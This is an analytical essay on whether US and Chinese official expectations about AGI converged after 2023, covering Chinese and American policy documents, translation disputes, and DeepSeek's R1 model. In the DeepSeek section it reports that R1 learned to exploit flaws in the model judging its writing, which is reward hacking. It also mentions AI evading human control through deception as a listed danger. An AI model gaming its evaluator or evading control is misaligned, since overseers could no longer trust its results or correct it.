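# Evidence of converging US and Chinese expectations about AGI since 2023

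## What an expectation about AGI is, and how official signals reveal it

Officials, scholars and companies in the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, disagree about how far the technology will go. Much of the disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In 2023 many observers thought that Washington expected AGI while Beijing expected AI to be a useful industrial technology. Whether the two governments now expect similar things affects the prospects of a restraint agreement, in which both would limit the development of the most capable AI. A government that regards AGI as a fantasy has little reason to negotiate over it. One that thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the other may refuse any agreement, or may want one badly if it expects to come second.

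Definitions of AGI vary somewhat. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines it as AI that can equal or outdo people in most mental abilities, among them planning, creativity and continual learning, on many different kinds of task. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories use a plainer standard, "smart enough to do human work", and treat AGI as one long-term goal among several. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not it is close to AGI or superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement means AI does the research that produces better AI, which then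 does that research better.

### The three parts of an expectation

An expectation about AGI contains three separate beliefs: how soon AGI will come, how decisive an advantage it will give, and how dangerous it is.

The first is a matter of dates. The extreme case of the second is what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as one state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to hold that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would confer it, since the leading state would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level. But they point out that a rival may act on the fear of such an advantage even if the advantage is technically impossible, and in the worst case may start a war to prevent it. A government's belief about this therefore matters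 whether or not it is correct.

The third belief concerns the dangers of the technology itself, which are accidents, misuse, and loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system). Fear that the other country will get AGI first belongs under "how decisive" instead. The two are easy to confuse in Chinese texts because the word *anquan* means both safety and security.

Two hypothetical states could both expect AGI in about five years and still have reason to pursue different policies. Leaders of the first believe that the winner will gain a lasting military lead and that their engineers can control the systems, so they have reason to race. Leaders of the second believe that a laggard would catch up within a year and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so they have reason to ask for limits. Saying that both "now believe in AGI" would be true but of very little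 use to a negotiator. Convergence therefore means that the US and Chinese governments' expectations have moved closer on at least one of the three parts, and any claim of convergence has to specify which.

The parts of an expectation can also affect one another. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a view common in San Francisco and Washington that if automating AI research is the deciding factor, whoever starts recursive self-improvement first wins. For someone who accepts this, a lead of a few months could settle the contest, so asking how soon AGI will arrive becomes almost the same as asking how decisive it will be. Someone who expects AGI on the same date but thinks it will spread gradually, like electricity, doesn't have this reason to hurry.

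### Who speaks for each government

"Beijing expects" and "Washington expects" are shorthand. A government is made up of leaders, ministries and advisers who may disagree, and the companies around it have views and interests of their own. In September 2025, for instance, The Wire China described American commissions and prominent think tanks pressing for an "AGI Manhattan Project" while the Trump administration appeared more skeptical of AGI and cared more about the global position of American technology. On the Chinese side, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns against supposing that all policy descends from Xi Jinping, or that officials fully control the companies. An observer therefore has to ask who is speaking, and with what authority. Roughly, from most to least authoritative:

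| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Xi's own words, Politburo readouts and the party's collective documents | Laws |
| State Council plans | Executive orders |
| Ministers' essays | The president's remarks |
| The party journal *Qiushi* | Advisers' posts |
| *People's Daily* | Reports of congressional commissions |
| Scholars | Companies |
| Companies | |

The Chinese column follows a rule that The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) attributes to Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics. Under this rule, the authority of a comment depends on where its issuer stands in the institutional hierarchy. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, explains the ranking. Party leaders argue in internal channels, then publish the outcome in set phrases (*tifa*) to instruct the bureaucracy. The most authoritative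 texts are those the leadership has approved collectively, such as five-year plans and the reports of Party Congresses. A Congress report takes about a year to draft and attracts several thousand suggested revisions. Such a text is good evidence of what the leaders settled on, but not of how much they disagreed beforehand.

Xi's views on AI have mostly reached outsiders through readouts, the official summaries that a government publishes after a meeting. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, holds study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation of the readout from April 2025, largely paraphrases Xi in paragraphs that open with "Xi Jinping emphasized" or "Xi Jinping pointed out". Full speeches on AI are rarer. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China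 Studies called Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai one of his most significant public interventions on the subject, and noted that outsiders had seen only summaries of his richest earlier remarks.

Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statements by Xi and the Politburo, and they direct ministries and provinces. The order in the middle of the column is loose. *People's Daily* runs editorials and, one step down, "commentator" articles, and Wang reports that both carry views approved by the party's Central Committee. An editorial there can outrank an essay that a minister signs personally. Wang's example of a weaker, personally signed article is a 2015 piece on the timeline for national rejuvenation by Qu Qingshan, then head of the party's history research office. Qu's post made the article hard to dismiss, but it appeared in a Beijing city newspaper with no visible endorsement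 from the central leadership. *Qiushi* carried an article on AI in November 2026. The rank of a *Qiushi* article depends largely on who wrote it, since a text by Xi has Xi's rank wherever it appears. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* relays Miller's view that the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, does not speak for the leadership at all. Miller considers it a commercial paper, even though *People's Daily* owns it.

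Scholars rank low as a signal of official expectations, but their ideas can appear before officials adopt them. Wang traces Xi's 2016 call for a "world-class military" to air force theorists who had written about a "world-class air force" several years earlier. Logogram finds that Chinese scientists have real leeway until the leadership settles on a view. After that they have much less, and a prominent figure may simply be passing on a message. The audience helps show whether speakers are giving their own views or passing on a message. Most of the AI warnings that Logogram collected were in Chinese and on local platforms, often in speeches to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to have been a show for foreigners.

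The American column is ordered more by legal force than by closeness to the leader. Laws bind the president. An executive order binds federal agencies within the limits of the law, and the next president can revoke it. Remarks and posts have no legal force, though a president's remark may announce an order that follows within days. Commissions advise Congress and may be well ahead of the White House or disagree with it. Companies come last because they do not speak for the state and because they benefit when people hold certain beliefs. For example, OpenAI's claim in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030" would help a firm seeking chips, power and lighter rules, whether or not it is true.

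The other side may still pay attention to a low-ranked signal. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. So a chief executive's forecast may shape what Beijing thinks Washington expects, even if nobody in the White House shares it.

### How far a signal should move an observer

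A statement's authority determines whose view it represents, but not whether it reveals a belief about AGI. That depends on how much more likely the signal is if the government holds the belief than if it does not.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An analyst puts a 30% probability on the proposition that a government expects AGI within five years. A minister then makes a statement that is three times likelier if the government holds that belief: say a 60% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it does not. Out of 100 imaginary cases, the government holds the belief in 30, and the statement appears in 18 of those. It does not hold the belief in 70, and the statement appears in 14 of those. The analyst has heard the statement, so only the 32 cases that contain it remain in play. The belief is present in 18 of them, or about 56%. In terms of odds, the analyst multiplies the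 starting odds by the ratio:

3/7 × 3 = 9/7, or about 56%.

If the statement were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 30%, no matter how senior the speaker or how striking the words.

An order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 comes close to this last case. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An executive order is among the most authoritative signals. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the new name covers exactly what US law already defined as AI, and that Trump had argued for it because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A president could want that change whether he expected superintelligence next year or never. China's comment on the new name, made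 two days before Trump signed the order, was no more revealing. In Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a reporter asked why the American side had used "super intelligence" when presenting the results of a visit. A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American wording, which is compatible with almost any belief about AGI. The order could also mislead later readers, since "super intelligence" in an American document from after that date may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

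Analysts have to estimate the ratio, and those who estimate it differently will read similar texts in opposite ways. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concluded that Xi gave AGI no particular emphasis at the April 2025 study session. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* presents Xi's speech to the Politburo's earlier AI session, in 2018, as a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions without using the term. A government could call for theoretical breakthroughs and control of key technologies whether it wants AGI or better factories, so such language should change an observer's view only slightly in either direction. Silence is also weak evidence, since leaders who expected AGI might have good reasons not to discuss it.

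How often a phrase appears in a single text is a poor guide to its importance, which depends on its place in authoritative documents and its acceptance among leaders. Wang criticizes analysts for emphasizing that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one.

Repetition across many texts can also mislead, because the texts may be copying one statement. In his Shanghai speech of July 17, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) asked four questions, the first about how people should live with machines that begin to think. Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), datelined Beijing the same day, repeated all four word for word. Four months later, two scholars opened a *Guangming Daily* article, *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), with the same questions. These three publications count as one piece of evidence. If the analyst in the invented example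 counted them as three independent signals, the estimate would rise from 30% to 92% instead of 56%.

Officials also repeat a leader's phrases verbatim to show loyalty, a practice Wang describes by its Chinese name, *biaotai*. A repeated phrase is therefore evidence of discipline, but hardly any evidence that the official shares the belief. An official's failure to repeat a phrase is more informative, because it may point to a dispute within the party.

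Actions are usually stronger evidence than words if they require some sacrifice. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* explains that some pledges are credible because whoever makes them will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. Mobilizing troops in a crisis is the classic costly signal, and Patell and Guest use it to show that a sacrifice conveys resolve because a state without resolve would rather not make it. The sacrifice makes the signal less likely when the belief is absent, which raises the test's ratio.

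However, a large sacrifice is evidence of an expectation only if a government without that expectation would not make it. A government that spends heavily on a hundred thousand advanced chips could want them for search engines, factory robots or weapons design as easily as for AGI. If a government held back its own best companies for months so that inspectors could look for signs of loss of control, that would be much better evidence of fear than any speech, because officials who saw no danger would have nothing to gain from the delay.

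In the standard models of signaling, a state's character stays fixed, but Patell and Guest object that real intentions shift as officials come and go and as those who remain change their minds. Even if a costly signal in 2023 was good evidence of what the Biden administration expected, it is weak evidence of what Trump's officials expected in 2026.

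## How far apart Washington and Beijing stood in 2023 and 2024

Documents from 2023 only partly support the usual account that American officials were preparing for AGI while Chinese officials were thinking about factories. Neither government published a date by which it expected AGI. The Chinese leadership named *tongyong rengong zhineng* as something to develop, while President Biden's main order on AI that year did not mention AGI. Any evidence of a large gap has to come from what the documents imply, what each state funded, and what the people around each government believed.

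### The Chinese documents

Most arguments about Chinese ambitions begin with the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by the first date, 400 billion by the second and 1 trillion by the third. Long passages deal with farms, warehouses, courts and care for the elderly. None of the plan's targets refers to general artificial intelligence (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The term appears once in the Chinese text, in a box of eight research topics, where the first entry ends by calling for data-driven mathematical models and theories of it.

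The plan goes further in two other passages. One calls for "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together, with learning and thinking that "approach or exceed" human levels (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The other calls for China to join international research on the "alienation" of robots and on supervising them safely. But the plan's stated priorities are employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and it describes no scenario in which people lose control. On how decisive AI would be, the plan describes a contest for first-mover advantage and the technological "commanding heights", terms a government could also use for other technologies, such as batteries.

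On April 28, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The readout included the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险, which says that officials should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, foster an ecosystem for innovation, and take the prevention of risks seriously. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no Politburo readout had promoted such systems before. Irene, in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, thought it was also the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi, who had not used it at the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI.

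The Politburo's sentence carries great authority, but it is very short and everything around it is about industry. In the paragraph that Irene quotes, it comes right after instructions on electric cars, charging stations, energy storage and the power grid. The sentence gives no date and no hint that whoever builds the technology first will dominate. The word "risks" could mean anything from chatbots that criticize the party to machines that escape control.

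### Why translators disagree

Heide lists three English translations of the Politburo's phrase: AGI, "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The choice matters because AGI would mean China's leaders were asking for machines that match people, while general-purpose AI would mean they were asking for models that can do many different jobs, which ChatGPT already did. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, chose AGI. DigiChina had translated the same phrase in the 2017 plan as "common AI".

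The word *tongyong* on its own favors the modest reading, since elsewhere in the 2017 plan it simply means "general-purpose", as in high-end *tongyong* chips. But the history of the full phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, favors AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, described that history in an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*. According to them, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who spent years in China, popularized the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the same concept. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but feared that people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang consider the matter settled, because their team has also studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses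 after the Chinese.

This evidence probably settles less than they suggest. The history shows what researchers meant when they introduced the term, but by 2023 city governments and stockbrokers were using it too. CSET's own *China's Cognitive AI Research* translates it as "General Purpose AI". Even writers who add "AGI" in parentheses may not mean a machine equal to people. On the day of the Politburo meeting, a Chinese securities firm published a note about it that explained the term as AGI, meaning machines that think like people and serve many purposes. The firm then recommended that investors watch smart cars, smart appliances, smart buildings and care for the elderly, because networks of connected devices would need something broader than single-purpose AI. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that Heide cites, defined the term as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the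 ability to learn. That is more than a chatbot could offer in 2023, but the definition includes no comparison with human ability.

Context is a better guide than the dictionary to what *tongyong rengong zhineng* means. In the weeks after the meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. Many of them, as Heide describes them, concern supplies for large models. Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a supercomputing center would pool and subsidize computing power, and a "data partnership" with nine initial members would provide training material. However, the city also promised to support research on reasoning and agentic behavior, on alternative routes to general AI, and on aligning systems with human intentions. It would have had less reason to fund this research if it wanted only better office software, so AGI is a plausible translation here.

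The Politburo's sentence is weak evidence of what China's leaders expected from AI, because they would have approved it whether they wanted Chinese companies to match ChatGPT or expected machines to equal people. The same argument arose again in March 2026, when China's new five-year plan called for exploring "development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, readers who started with opposite translations of the phrase came to regard it as ambiguous.

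### The American documents

Washington officials talked about very advanced AI more freely than they wrote about it. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted that Biden had described an Oval Office meeting on whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and that superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings. Washington's policy experts were also divided. O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment, was unconvinced, arguing that companies might run short of good data and affordable computing power, and that attention to hypothetical systems was letting them avoid questions about the products they were already selling.

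Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used, and to share the results of safety tests. It listed possible dangers of powerful models, including help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Biden's officials evidently thought that more dangerous models could arrive soon, but nothing in the order suggests that they expected human-level AI, meaning models that could match people at most work.

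The national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. It also told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of such models before release, including tests of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models, which comes close to a concern about recursive self-improvement. Because the memorandum treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security, it is better evidence than the 2023 order that the administration thought AI decisive. But it does not name AGI or give a date. When presenting it, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the government had to prepare for a whole spectrum of possibilities about where AI would be in 2025, 2027 and 2030. He was expressing uncertainty rather than an expectation that AGI would arrive by any of those years.

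The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was blunter, urging Congress in November 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It set no deadline. The proposal shows that some of Congress's advisers thought AGI close and decisive enough to justify a crash program, but it was not government policy and doesn't show that Biden agreed.

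Better evidence about Biden's officials comes from their restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which cost American companies revenue. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the policy to a belief that the two countries were racing to AGI and that restricting chips would slow China down. It cites Axios reporters who found that every background conversation with Biden's senior aides returned to the subject of China. But a government worried about missiles and surveillance would also restrict chips, and the first broad controls date from October 2022, before ChatGPT. The controls strongly suggest that the administration considered AI decisive, but they are weaker evidence that it expected AGI.

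Counting mentions of "AGI" in official texts would therefore, strangely, put Beijing ahead of Washington in 2023. Irene wrote at the time that Western politicians left "AGI" to science fiction while Chinese officials had embraced it. But earlier examples mostly show how loosely Chinese officials used the term. In 2019 a newspaper of China's prosecutors discussed who would be criminally responsible for the acts of "AGI robots", and in 2021 Beijing began funding an "AGI Innovation Park".

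### What researchers expected

Without official dates, surveys of researchers are the nearest substitute. The best-known comparison, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had taken their first degrees in China put an even chance of this 28 years away, compared with 76 years for those who had studied in the United States, contrary to the stereotype that Americans expect it sooner.

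The comparison has serious limits because the researchers answered in 2016, the national groups were small, and many of the Chinese graduates may have been working in America. In a 2023 survey by the same team, 2,778 respondents put the date for an even chance at 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. This suggests that researchers in general had come to expect AGI sooner, but the figures combine all countries, so they don't show whether Chinese researchers in 2023 expected it sooner or later than Americans did. Officials in either country may have believed something else.

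### First contacts between the governments

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. It warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and mentioned the problem of controlling them, so the two governments shared some language about AI's dangers well before 2025. Later that month Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to start talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to a CSIS summary of their article, researchers at Tsinghua University thought the talks had the best prospects in social governance and in using AI against crime and terrorism, which are only loosely related to AGI.

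American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who thought AGI impossible could have agreed to this too, since existing software is unreliable enough to justify it.

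### Whether China already had an AGI program

Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese documents leave out. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in September 2025 that China was not racing toward AGI. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably an inadequate one, and that there was no sign of a major state investment resembling a Manhattan Project. Perhaps their most interesting evidence is that officials put more effort into getting businesses to adopt AI after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told a House committee that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan distinguishes officials from Chinese technology leaders and researchers,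 who discuss AGI openly.

The 2017 plan is the best documentary evidence that Beijing was not racing to build AGI, since almost all of it concerns research capacity, industry and public services. The argument is weaker where it relies on an absence of evidence, because public documents reveal little about military research, where secrecy would be greatest. The Manhattan Project is also a demanding standard, since the United States had no such project for AGI either. A state could fund several institutes to pursue AGI without a crash program, and its advisers could want AGI while doubting that it was imminent.

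CSET's July 2022 report *China's Advanced AI Research*, published before ChatGPT existed, already described the pursuit of "general AI" as part of China's national strategy. In an op-ed, CSET researchers argued that China pursues applications and AGI at the same time. They were responding to two American commentators, Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for concentrating on applications. The state-backed routes to AGI they listed include large language models, AI modeled on the brain, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the real world or in a close simulation of it.

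The best evidence for CSET's case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). According to the Jamestown Foundation, the institute opened in 2020 with support from Beijing's city government and two national ministries. It was led by Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who had returned from UCLA, and its task was to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities. The translation dispute hardly matters here, because the institute's stated goal is human-level ability, whichever English term is used for it.

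The other main evidence comes from Wuhan, a large inland city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform", at first to bring AI into the city's industry and science. In November 2022 Peking University set up a Wuhan institute with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that is supposed to contain millions of people. Developers feed it data about individuals, groups and public services, let software agents interact inside it, and observe the effects of different policies. Zhu said it could help officials manage very large cities, for instance by monitoring how people move around.

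The argument that this simulator could lead to AGI depends on Zhu's theory that an AI needs values to motivate it and an environment to explore, and that it becomes more general as it learns from what happens there. Hannas and colleagues report that developers expect data from all human activity to produce AGI, with each use improving the system and making it more useful. They also found that China's National Natural Science Foundation included simulations of this kind in a January 2025 guide for AGI research, which points to national as well as local support.

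Hannas and colleagues show convincingly that Chinese public bodies paid scientists who wanted to build AGI, but their claim that AGI is a national goal is less convincing. Much of the support for it comes from institutes' websites, city notices and scientists' speeches, which carry far less authority than texts China's leaders approve. Scientists who need grants have reason to describe a planning tool as a step toward AGI, and a city has reasons unrelated to AGI to want a tool that tracks its residents. The theory also makes the claim hard to test, because if putting AI into factories and streets counts as pursuing AGI, then even evidence that Beijing cared mainly about applications supports the claim.

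Wuhan's AI Computing Center is also small enough that a government could have built it without expecting AGI soon. It grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an Nvidia H100, a standard American training chip of the time, manages about one at the precision normally used for training. If the Wuhan figure uses the same precision, the center equaled about 400 H100s, while Meta used up to 16,000 to train a single model in 2024. The center also had more than 80 industrial partners by the end of 2022. Its capacity may still suit Zhu's approach, which aims to learn from little data.

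The Jamestown Foundation goes further than CSET and argues that AGI has been a horizon of Chinese state policy since 2017. Its case depends heavily on translation. Jamestown treats the phrase in the 2017 plan's box as a core research target, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. It also counts provincial events as steps toward AGI, including a December 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 enterprises and came with a center for integrating "general AI" with industry. "General-purpose" is at least as good a translation there. The problem is clearest where Jamestown takes a 2025 industry ministry meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. Officials at the meeting discussed "general large models" alongside "industry-specific large models", so "general" just meant "not built for one industry".

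*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research center CNAS, takes a middle position. It describes China's approach as messy and still developing, with AGI a growing priority for Beijing but not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports a similar view. Some parts of the Chinese state were funding research aimed at human-level AI, but the leadership's own texts gave no indication of when it might arrive or whether it would be decisive.

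If CSET is right about BIGAI and Wuhan, part of the convergence that observers reported after 2024 was foreigners noticing work that China had already begun. A BIGAI project that they discovered in 2025, for example, may have been running since 2020. Hannas and colleagues complain that the Wuhan work attracted no attention outside China, and they say that only DeepSeek's success made analysts abroad reassess China's position. American officials may have been less surprised than most, since Transformer names CSET among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. To show that Beijing's own expectations changed, an analyst would need to compare its leaders' statements from before and after 2025.

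## DeepSeek and the reasoning models of early 2025

If China's leaders did change their minds about AGI, the most likely reason was the success of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the best-known model of this kind, o1, four months earlier and kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and build on it, though it withheld the training data.

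### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. DeepSeek first made an experimental version called R1-Zero. For each problem, usually in mathematics or programming, the model produced 16 attempts and a program checked the final answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. An equally weighted format reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, but nobody showed it how to reason or graded the steps.

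The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15. It gave every attempt a number, A, which determined how strongly training pushed the model toward that attempt or away from it:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four correct attempts. It learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every reward then equals the mean.

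Over 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as the model rechecked its own work more often. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team alternated reinforcement learning with training on examples, including about 800,000 samples of reasoning, writing, translation and other tasks.

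The method depends on a reliable way to check answers. For tasks like writing, the team had to use another model as the judge, and found that with too much training R1 learned to exploit the judge's flaws. Guo and colleagues nevertheless predict that machines will surpass people at any task a checker can evaluate, however complex. This bold forecast leaves out the great deal of intellectual work that can't be checked this way.

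The published scores, with o1's taken from OpenAI's own reports because DeepSeek had trouble reaching the model from mainland China, were as follows:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
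| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and OpenAI's model were about equal at mathematics and programming contests. R1's lead on the AIME means little, since the test has only 30 questions. OpenAI's model was better at science and knew far more facts, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December. DeepSeek was therefore some months behind the American frontier with R1, roughly as far behind as the best Chinese models are in late 2026.

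### What the cost figures include

Much of the excitement was about a price of $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training of V3, the model on which R1 was built. The report states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and it also doesn't include salaries. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 at the same rental price, including $202,000 for R1-Zero but excluding preliminary experiments on a smaller model. The training runs that led directly to R1 therefore cost about $5.9 million.

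Running a company that can do this costs far more. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which appeared before R1's full release, reports chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, although the company publicly acknowledged only 10,000 older ones. At an assumed $25,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.25 billion. Some commentators calculated that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, but that ratio means little unless both figures exclude the same expenses.

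The reported hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training text to the computation it needs, and predicted about 2.5 million hours for V3. DeepSeek was efficient, but it still followed the usual relationship between computation and capability. A rival with more chips could copy its published methods and train a larger model.

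### The reaction in Beijing

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had wanted to build AGI well before R1. In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said "our destination is AGI" and that it could take "two, five, or ten years" but would come in his lifetime. He called mathematics and code natural testing grounds because a system can teach itself where answers can be checked. R1 later learned in close to this way. He said his main obstacle was the American ban on advanced chips rather than money.

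Liang said much less about whether AGI would be decisive or dangerous. DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity but not competition or safety. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of leaked minutes from a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026, found that AGI was still his overriding aim and that its dangers never came up. He also expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for the time being. His views show that a Chinese founder could expect AGI on a timetable similar to Silicon Valley's, but they predate the shock and he does not speak for the government.

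Liang's first recorded meeting with a top leader came on the day of R1's release, when Premier Li Qiang gathered experts and entrepreneurs to comment on a draft of the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy to the legislature. Reuters, in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, noted how young he looked among gray-haired academics and officials. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) does not mention AI. Li's staff must have invited Liang before R1 came out, at least a week before the market fell, so they cannot have been responding to the global reaction to R1, though they may have noticed V3 in December. Li did not go on to invite many AI founders to these meetings. When the chief executive of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, attended in January 2026, Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight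 Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* listed Liang as the only previous attendee from the AI industry.

Xi's symposium on private business took place on February 17, 2025, after the shock. He promised fair access to markets, affordable credit and protection of entrepreneurs' legal rights. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) names six executives who spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the phone maker Xiaomi, a chip company, a robot company and a producer of animal feed. Footage described by CGTN (2025) shows that Liang attended, but he was not one of the six.

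RIETI, a Japanese research institute, took his presence as a demonstration that China had made AI a core part of its national strategy. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Xi expected AGI. He had strong reasons to invite the founder of China's most celebrated start-up even if he thought AGI was a fantasy. He wanted to restore confidence after years of pressure on technology companies, and the guest who attracted the most attention was Jack Ma of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public life in 2020. The invitation was about as likely whether or not Xi took AGI seriously, so its ratio, in the terms of the earlier numerical example, is close to 1.

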